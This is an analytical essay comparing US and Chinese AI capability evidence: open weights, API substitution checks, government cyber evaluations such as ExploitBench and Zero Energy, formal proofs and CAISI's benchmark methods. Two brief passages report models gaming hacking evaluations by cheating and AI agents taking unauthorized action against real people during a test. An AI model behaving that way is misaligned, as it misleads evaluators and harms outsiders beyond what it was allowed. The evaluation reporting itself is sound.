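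Releases also help new companies get noticed. USCC names Moonshot and the Shanghai company MiniMax as examples of firms that used popular open models to attract staff, investors and customers. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares doubled on the first day of trading. TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) reports that Moonshot started a new funding round in June at six times its valuation six months earlier. Investors had many reasons to like both companies, but a widely used model is good publicity for a firm that investors might not otherwise have heard of.

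Liang put more emphasis on respect, which he thought helped with recruitment. He said technical people get a sense of accomplishment when others follow their work, and he described open source as "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". His motive differs from Yang's, but it still gives DeepSeek a reason to publish that is unrelated to convincing foreign governments of China's strength.

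### Is the Chinese state sending a message?

The government may be the real sender of the signal, with companies going along for commercial reasons. A release would be a costly signal from Beijing only if the government chose it or at least bore some of its cost.

There is good evidence that the Chinese government encourages open models. USCC traces official support for open-source AI platforms from a 2017 national plan through the 2021 five-year plan to the "AI+" program of August 2025. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI, and others have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. Lambert's *On China's open source AI trajectory* (Interconnects) describes a Beijing city plan that encourages developers to release large, "autonomous and controllable" models. Kotasthane and colleagues add that provincial vouchers cover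 20 to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training.

The growth in Chinese open models is at least consistent with the policy. USCC counts 32 in 2022 and 337 in 2025, a tenfold increase, while American open models roughly tripled from 213 to 622. But ChatGPT's success and the arrival of good American models to build on could explain much of the Chinese growth even without government support.

The evidence that companies themselves chose to release weights is stronger, particularly for the early releases. Kotasthane and colleagues find no sign that the party or the state had a role in DeepSeek's breakthrough. Interconnects suggests that AI was probably a fringe issue for the central government until then, and that companies chose openness to catch up with American competitors and win users quickly. "Fringe" seems too strong given the 2017 plan, but a plan that favors open platforms in general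 is very different from an instruction to publish R1.

Companies under the same national policy also made different choices. Baidu's chief executive argued for closed models until 2025, as did Yang before Moonshot changed course. After R1's release, according to Tsai, Alibaba's AI staff canceled their holidays and slept at the office until they had a competitive model. They were responding to a rival company in Hangzhou rather than to a national campaign.

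Most plausibly, Beijing adopted a strategy that companies had already started. In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time, announced an AI cooperation body of 29 countries, and promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Kotasthane and colleagues treat this as a clear use of Chinese AI for prestige. But a government can take credit for models this way without having decided when any of them were released. Observers could learn more about Beijing's wishes from releases if it began approving each one, as regulators have reportedly considered.

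Subsidies complicate this a little, because if provinces pay part of the cost of training through vouchers, the state has paid for part of what the company gives away. But vouchers make training cheaper whether or not the company releases the model, so they are evidence that the government wants capable AI and only weak evidence of why it might want foreigners to have it. The USCC itself leaves open whether China's approach is a strategic preference or an adaptation to having fewer chips.

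Foreign governments may still read a company's release as a message from its state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which made the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. If American analysts read Moonshot's releases the same way, they could be wrong about who decided to publish but right that a model made in Beijing adds to what China can do.

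### Evidence that nobody meant to send

People who think open weights are strong evidence can accept nearly all of this. A country that launches satellites to broadcast television still shows that it can launch them, whether or not it meant to impress other countries. Likewise, tests of K3 show what Moonshot could build, whether the company wanted customers, recruits or national pride.

Spence's theory doesn't require signals to be intentional either. He wrote that an applicant who gets an education "need not think of himself as signaling" and may just want the higher wage. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* likewise warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Spence used "signal" for things people can change about themselves, such as education, and "index" for things they can't, such as age. A published model is partly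 a signal and partly an index. Moonshot chose to release K3 and trained it with an audience in mind, but it can't change how the weights it released in July perform on other people's tests.

The business motive affects which abilities outsiders get to see. A company that wants developers to build on its model will publish one that is good at coding and cheap to run. It has less reason to publish a specialized system, such as one for weapons research, even if it has one. The releases therefore establish a minimum for Chinese capability in the areas where companies are looking for customers, but may provide very little evidence about capability in other areas.

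Business incentives can also explain why some American companies don't release their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on charging for access to models that nobody else can host, so they would have a good reason to keep their weights private whether their models were far ahead of China's or only slightly ahead.

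## The case that closed systems can prove their abilities too

Outsiders can learn what a closed AI model can do without having its weights. They can test it through the developer's service, read a report from a tester the developer chose and gave deeper access, or check the model's published work, such as a mathematical proof.

None of these allows everything a download does, but judging a country's capability may not require it. A foreign government mainly wants to know whether American companies could be much weaker than they say. Evidence that rules this out is useful even if it leaves a lot unknown about the model.

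### Testing a model through its developer's service

Outsiders can test a closed model through its hosted service with little cooperation from the developer. If the questions are hard and private, the developer can't get a good score just by claiming one. However, the developer may change or replace the model behind the service, which weakens the evidence.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation that no model had solved before. Luck could explain the difference between 3 and 6, but it is less likely to explain the second result. UK AISI knew it had a newer version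 and said so, but a customer who sees only the model's name may not know which version they are using.

Substitution is a more serious problem. A company that sells access to one model can answer some requests with another, usually to save money. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to detect this. They trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four open-weight models from text written by compressed versions of the same models. Accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, although earlier researchers had used such classifiers to tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable, because a hidden instruction could usually make it claim to be Meta's Llama.

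A statistical comparison of many answers did better at detecting a substitute model when every answer came from it, at least for larger models. When only a fifth of the answers came from the substitute, the comparison did no better than chance. Cai and colleagues also point out that a dishonest company could recognize questions from well-known benchmarks and send only those to the real model. Held-out questions make this harder, since the company doesn't know which requests to treat differently.

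A stronger check also uses the model's token probabilities. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a probability, and some services return the logarithms of the highest few. Changing the model's weights usually changes these numbers, so a tester can compare them with those from a copy of the real model. Cai and colleagues found this to be the strongest software check. But only OpenAI and its approved hosts have copies of GPT-6 Astra, so other testers can't use this method to confirm that a response came from it.

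They can still compare a service with its own past behavior. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months, asking for one token in reply. They averaged each token's log probability over 24 replies, did the same for the next 24, and calculated the typical difference:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

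Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. The numbers vary a little even when nothing has changed, partly because a service handles many requests at once. Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In laboratory trials the method could detect a single step of further training.

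They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models on hosted services and three at xAI and Microsoft's Azure. They found none in OpenAI's 19 models, which they had watched for a combined 6.9 years. Observation time totaled about 11 years for OpenAI, xAI and Azure together, and about 31 years for the remaining services, nearly all of them independent hosts, where the 34 changes occurred. This supports the case for closed systems, at least when compared with testing an open-weight model through a rented service rather than on one's own machines.

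The study's method can't distinguish a new model from new chips or software, and no company that Chauvin and colleagues contacted would give details of a suspected change. The method also works only on services that return probabilities, and 23% of the services they reached through OpenRouter did. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic's service as returning none in March 2025.

Newer methods can catch subtler substitution, but public weights still help. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only the text of the answers. Differences in settings between honest hosts shift all of a model's answers a little, while occasional substitution produces a few answers the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. Judging how unlikely those answers are presumably requires a copy of the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) deals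 only with companies that host open-weight models.

Foreign testers may also have trouble reaching the real model if the developer doesn't serve their country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 without regional restrictions. Their answers often differed from those of the official services, and some evidence suggested that they were substituting other models. An analyst who relied on one could easily underestimate American AI.

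Cai and colleagues think the best remedy is hardware. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can produce a signed record of the software and weights running inside it. In their trial with a small model, running the model there reduced output by less than 3% when the chip was handling 64 requests at once. A customer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer rather than the AI company. That might not reassure the Chinese government, since the chips in the trial came from Nvidia, another American company.

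Secretly substituting one model for another matters less to someone judging a country's abilities than to a customer who wants a particular model. Suppose an American company answered a tester's questions with a stronger, more expensive model than the one it sells. The score would be too high for the product, but the company would still have the stronger model. If it used a weaker, cheaper model instead, the score would be too low. In both cases, the company can run a model at least as good as the score indicates.

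This reasoning fails if the hidden model comes from another country. An American service could quietly use Kimi, or a Chinese one could use Claude, and the tester would credit the wrong country.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model before its weights are public. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on July 23, 2026, a week after the model launched and four days before its weights were due to be released.

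CAISI (2026) explains that the agencies ran only some of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". It doesn't name the host or describe the terms of access. But the weights weren't yet public, so the testers almost certainly used a hosted version rather than running the model on their own servers.

The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks based on real software flaws. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a South China Morning Post article, gives the overall scores to one decimal place. The other figures come from CAISI.

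| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most serious outcome | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

K3 was still ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average in The Last Ones. K3 also completed the full attack once, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the simulated network had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a way in.

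The gap between K3 and the American models is too large for small differences in setup to explain. Moonshot also had little reason to offer a weakened model in the week of its launch. It is more plausible that the hosting arrangements kept the agencies from getting K3's best performance. CAISI also warns that it based its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. K3's safeguards probably didn't lower its scores, since they didn't stop the model from attempting the tasks.

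Six days earlier, Axios had also relied on the hosted K3 when it declared that America's lead had been erased, so the two conclusions differed mostly because they used different tests. Access to the weights wouldn't have settled whether general rankings or hacking tests better represent a country's ability.

Once Moonshot had published the weights, outsiders could run ExploitBench on K3 themselves and check its 32.2% score. They couldn't check the American scores, including the 76.2%, because the agencies had again tested special versions without the outer safeguards. A skeptic in Beijing could also point out that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, promptly cited the result as evidence that America was still ahead.

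### Privileged access: the Astra tests

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, before its public release and with its hacking safeguards turned off. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on December 1.

Zero Energy is a simulated company network with much better security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

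GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A real company might have noticed the attack and stopped it.

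Even so, the test made one of OpenAI's statements much more believable. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's word alone would have been weak evidence, but UK AISI's results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

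A government outside the arrangement has only the participants' word for this. Chinese officials can't run GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, and if they don't have Zero Energy, they can't repeat the test on any model. They have to trust that OpenAI supplied the model it named, and that UK AISI counted the runs fairly and accurately reported how much the setup error helped.

Chinese officials would have to trust the British testers' skill as well as their honesty. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test can look more capable than it is, so the testers have to read the records of what it did and recognize any cheating.

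UK AISI's staff work for an ally of the United States. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. UK AISI has also described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, so presumably either company could stop cooperating if it disliked the results. A suspicious reader could imagine Britain exaggerating American abilities to deter China, or publishing only the findings that suited it.

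There are good reasons to doubt that the Astra results were a bluff meant to influence Beijing. UK AISI disclosed the setup error, which weakened its own headline result. It had also disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests took unauthorized action against real people and organizations, which was embarrassing for a testing body to admit. And Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses after the results, so a bluff would have meant frightening British companies without cause.

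Irregular, a private company that evaluates AI models, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding new flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, though neither model solved any in the top category. This makes a simple mistake by UK AISI less likely. But the two testers have worked together before, and if both relied on OpenAI for access, their agreement can't rule out a problem with what OpenAI supplied.

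A tester that both countries trusted would do more to persuade Beijing. Letting Chinese experts watch a test would too, though OpenAI and the American government would have obvious reasons to refuse. For now, the Astra results are strong evidence for London and Washington and somewhat weaker evidence for Beijing.

### Outputs that prove themselves

A developer can also demonstrate a model's abilities without giving anyone access to it, if the model produces something outsiders can check. Mathematics is well suited to this because a proof can be extremely hard to find but routine to check.

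To make a proof checkable by computer, someone writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Readers don't need to trust the author, but they do need to trust the program and make sure that the formal statement describes the problem they care about.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a $1 million reward. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's proof shows that it can, with speeds becoming infinite under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026).

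A mathematician in Beijing can verify the theorem without an OpenAI account. The proof also avoids contamination, because no published solution existed for the model to memorize. It therefore establishes that a person or system at OpenAI had a correct proof by September 8.

Checking the proof doesn't confirm the number of agents, the 88 hours or the amount of human help, because the same proof would pass if a team of people had written it. A government could reasonably think that unlikely, since mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without success, but it would be relying on its judgment of what people can do rather than on the checker.

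The question of human help led to a public dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with extensive help from AI, that flows can break down even without an outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) recounts in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

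Checking the proofs can't settle who had the idea first. That question matters a lot for judging how original OpenAI's system is, but much less for judging American capability. Even if Buckmaster is entirely right, mathematicians working with American AI still found a way to solve one of the most famous problems in the field.

A stronger objection is that the proof doesn't reveal how much computing power it took. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. A rival government would want to know how much computing power that required, because a system that can work on hard problems every day is more useful than one that can do so only once a year.

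### Why the number of attempts matters

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The number of results makes secret human authorship much less plausible, because a company might hide one team of mathematicians but would struggle to hide enough of them to produce hundreds of new results at once.

Some of the manuscripts were easier to check than others. The Xena Project (November 2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, estimated that about 45% of them, or roughly 325 of the 722, had computer-checkable proof code. For the rest, readers had to follow the argument themselves or wait for specialists to do it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error a day after the release, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing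 722 manuscripts...*. Three is a small share of 722, but readers had had only a day to find errors.

*New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), a commentary on the release, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made at least some progress on about 9% of them:

372 ÷ 4,000 = 0.093

That result is remarkable if specialists had tried and failed to solve the problems. It also means that the model produced nothing worth publishing on about nine problems in ten. Someone who saw only the successes might think the model could solve almost any problem.

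A list of successes can mislead when it omits the number of attempts. In a hypothetical case, Laboratory A's model solves 1% of open problems and is tried on 4,000, while Laboratory B's solves 50% and is tried on 80. Each laboratory should expect to publish about 40 solutions. If the problems are similar, the two lists will look much the same, although B's model is fifty times as likely to solve the next problem.

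A proof that passes a sound computer checker is correct however many attempts the model made, whereas a model can guess some right answers on a multiple-choice test. The number of attempts does affect how much an observer can infer from the proof about the model's reliability. It also affects how many errors to expect in manuscripts without proof code, since a model that writes thousands of arguments will probably produce some that are convincing but wrong.

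Outsiders can count the manuscripts, but they have only OpenAI's word for the 4,000 attempts. A company could leave out some failures to look stronger. To address this suspicion, it could publish the list of problems before the run, or a digital fingerprint of the list if it wanted to keep the problems secret until afterward. Even then, it could have done an earlier private run to find out which problems the model could solve. Letting outside mathematicians choose new problems and watch the results come in would be better, though that would be closer to privileged testing.

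Proofs are also weak evidence of how well a model does ordinary work. A model that can settle an old question in geometry may still misread a customer's request or lose track of a long office project, and proof checkers can't grade most of what governments and companies want done. Some abilities probably carry over, but finding out which would take other tests. The manuscripts don't show how many months the unreleased model is ahead of the public ones, either.

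Still, the proofs persuade a different audience than the Astra tests do. The Chinese government may doubt a British report on an American model, but it can run the proof code on its own computers.

| Kind of proof | Who can check it | What it can establish | What outsiders must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with the hardware | What this model can do, on any test and at any later date | How the developer made it |
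| Hosted service | Any customer the developer accepts | What the service could do on the day of the test | Which model answered, and at what cost |
| Privileged testing | The chosen tester | What a model can do before release or without safeguards | The tester's honesty and skill, and the version supplied |
| Checkable outputs | Anyone, for results with proof code | That a result is correct and existed by a certain date | Failed attempts, computing cost, human help and ability at ordinary work |

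## Do outside tests of released weights catch inflated claims?

Outside testers have found three problems with the scores reported for open-weight models, though they didn't always need the weights to find them. A developer can exaggerate without publishing a false score by reporting only the tests on which its model does well. A score can also mislead because the model saw the questions in training, or because the score belongs to a different version from the one the public can download.

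### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old. CAISI tested the weights that month and, in results published on May 1, found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI installed the weights on rented cloud servers and used the settings DeepSeek recommended. As in its later test of GLM-5.2, it checked its setup by running GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score. The match is only weak evidence that DeepSeek reports its scores honestly, because if the scores had differed, CAISI would presumably have looked for a mistake in its own setup first.

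CAISI ran nine benchmarks. V4 did much worse than the best American models on three that DeepSeek's report had not included. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with puzzles that few people outside the ARC Prize Foundation have seen. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The table gives six of the nine results.

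| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
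| PortBench (software) | Held-out | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |

V4 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, whose questions are public, and 34 points behind on PortBench, whose questions DeepSeek had never seen. This is probably because most recent models do well on GPQA Diamond, while long programming and hacking tasks still separate strong models from weak ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pattern, with 87% on GPQA Diamond and 41% on PortBench, and V4 also did badly on the hacking challenges, even though they are public. CAISI's tests therefore showed that the choice of benchmarks had flattered V4, but they don't show whether DeepSeek also trained on the public questions.

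### From test scores to odds

To compare models overall, CAISI used item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. Students who sit different exams can't be ranked by their raw marks, so the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the whole record of right and wrong answers. CAISI treated models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance that a model succeeds at a task depends only on its ability, θ, minus the task's difficulty, δ:

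p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task has a 50% chance of success. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If one model has more ability than another, its odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task.

CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high:

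10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If those errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

A ratio of 14 can look small on an easy test. If GPT-5.5 succeeds on a task 99% of the time, V4 should succeed about 88% of the time, but if GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time, V4 should succeed less than 7% of the time. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of task would give average scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 47% for V4, close to what CAISI found on PortBench.

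DeepSeek's figures put V4 level with Opus 4.6, not GPT-5.5, so the ratio of 14 also doesn't measure how much DeepSeek exaggerated. Opus 4.6 scored 999 on CAISI's scale, 199 points above V4, which means its odds were about three times V4's. That ratio is far below 14, but it is still a substantial difference between two models that looked equal in DeepSeek's report.

The scoring model's main weakness is its assumption that a single number can describe ability. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and lost clearly on hacking and abstract reasoning. An overall score of 800 does not show these differences, and it would have been different if CAISI had given mathematics more weight.

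### Is CAISI's choice of tests fair?

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) traced most of the gap to the three benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report, and objected to each. CAISI had run only part of the hacking test on V4 and estimated the rest. Outsiders can't see PortBench. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

CAISI's weighting strengthens this objection. CAISI gave five fields equal weight and split each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. Of the nine tests it ran on V4, the hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only one in their field, so each counted for a fifth of the total, and PortBench counted for a tenth. Together, these three tests carried about half the weight.

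CAISI replies that it fixed the set of benchmarks before seeing the results. This is a good answer to the charge that it picked tests V4 would fail, but outsiders have only CAISI's word for it. None of the three tests appears in the results table CAISI published in December 2025 for an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its listed results and added ExploitBench. Testers have good reasons to replace benchmarks that have become too easy, but CAISI could remove the doubt by publishing its list before the next large Chinese release.

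The secrecy of PortBench is harder to fix. DeepSeek can't find out which tasks V4 failed or whether they were reasonable, but if CAISI published the tasks, PortBench would no longer be a held-out test. American companies have also had more opportunity than Chinese ones to see the questions, because CAISI tests closed models through cloud services. There is no sign that anyone took advantage of this. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released after CAISI had tested Opus 4.6, scored 61% on PortBench, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6.

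Even without PortBench, V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on the hacking challenges and 17 points on ARC-AGI-2. Anyone who thinks CAISI's tests are unfair, including a university in Beijing, can write a different test and run it on the same weights.

Brand and Lambert also objected to the software around the models. CAISI gave every model the same simple tools and a fixed limit on text, whereas developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding programs such as Claude Code. They pointed out that AI can't yet move an application from one programming language to another according to such benchmarks, although the Bun project had made such a move, changing about a million lines of code. This is a good reason to think that CAISI underestimated what all the models can do, but a weaker reason to think that it exaggerated the gap, since American models also do better with better tools.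 Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

### A government grading its rival

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win customers abroad. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and points out that CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing, while a private company's index shows it staying about the same.

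The department's leaders have encouraged this suspicion. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, issued a press release titled *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A reader in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether CAISI's staff, who work for Lutnick, would be free to report that DeepSeek had caught up.

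CAISI's published findings have been less one-sided than Lutnick's comments. In 2025 it found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less. In 2026 it found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged most comparable, on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI could have left these results out if it had simply wanted to make Chinese AI look bad.

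Britain's AISI reached a similar conclusion with its own tests. Like CAISI, it judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability about equal to that of Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but it found the model only equal to the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. Britain is an American ally, so its agreement won't convince everyone, but it makes a peculiarity of CAISI's tests a less likely explanation for CAISI's result.

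Political control over what CAISI publishes may be a bigger problem than bias in its scores. On August 13, 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to Lutnick citing press reports that someone had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments of models, and asked him to explain why (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna also wrote that Collin Burns lost the job of running CAISI in April after four days, and that his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months.

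Khanna belongs to the opposition and relied on journalists, so the letter doesn't establish that anyone blocked a report. Khanna also wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, which is easier to check. The Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation of December 2025 included such results. For example, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese. The published evaluations of V4 and GLM-5.2 contain nothing comparable.

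If officials choose which assessments to publish, the overall picture can be wrong even if every published score is correct. How this would distort the comparison isn't obvious. Officials who want to advertise American dominance might withhold results favorable to China, but officials worried about security might withhold details of dangerous abilities in any country's models. Khanna did not accuse CAISI of changing a score, and CAISI published another assessment of a Chinese model five weeks after his letter. Other testers can also fill gaps in the record for open-weight models.

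### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: one claim fails and another holds up

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When CAISI tested the models on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The 19-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A public test, SWE-bench Verified, supports this conclusion even without the private one. CAISI measured 75.3% on it for GLM-5.2 and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. Z.ai had limited its claim to "standard coding benchmarks" and to cases where the models generated similar amounts of text, so the claim may have been true on some set of tests. But a customer who read it as a general description of the model would have been disappointed.

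In the same assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking available at the time, although Z.ai had published no hacking scores for it. Outside tests can therefore raise an estimate of what a country can do as well as lower it.

Z.ai made claims about hacking when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 with further training, and that it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai also published an unfavorable comparison, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

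Several testers then checked the model:

- On September 17, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, quote that finding. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had no reason to exaggerate a rival's abilities except perhaps to warn about them.
- Irregular, the private testing company, ran it through 13 simulated attacks with many stages. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, more than any open model Irregular had tested before.
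- Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on October 30 and found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- The research group Epoch AI also ranked it first among open-weight models at hacking, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, explains.

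The Japanese government's result is the most useful for judging Z.ai's honesty, because it confirms the company's specific claim that hacking ability had doubled. The government had little to do with Z.ai and would probably have preferred a less dangerous answer. Outsiders still cannot check Z.ai's claim of a 50% gain on its in-house coding test, because Z.ai controls the test.

Z.ai made a doubtful claim in June and a sound one in August. It may have been more careful in August because by then it knew how closely governments would examine the model. It may also have had no need to exaggerate because GLM-5.3 was very good at hacking, but two releases aren't enough to tell.

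### Kimi K3's 35 benchmarks

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 30 wins for K3 over Claude Opus 4.8, 19 over GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Claude Fable 5. Anyone who treated the benchmarks as a fair sample of abilities would have concluded that K3 was better than Opus and about equal to Sol.

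However, the list was a strange sample of benchmarks. Twelve tested vision, twelve tested work as an agent, eight tested coding, and only three tested reasoning and knowledge. None tested hacking, biology or handling very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics.

Other people's tests gave a mixed picture:

| Source | Result for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks | Ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 |
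| Artificial Analysis, a general index | Third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| WebDev Arena, building web pages | First |
| KernelBench, writing fast code for AI chips | Level with Fable 5 at the top |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old |

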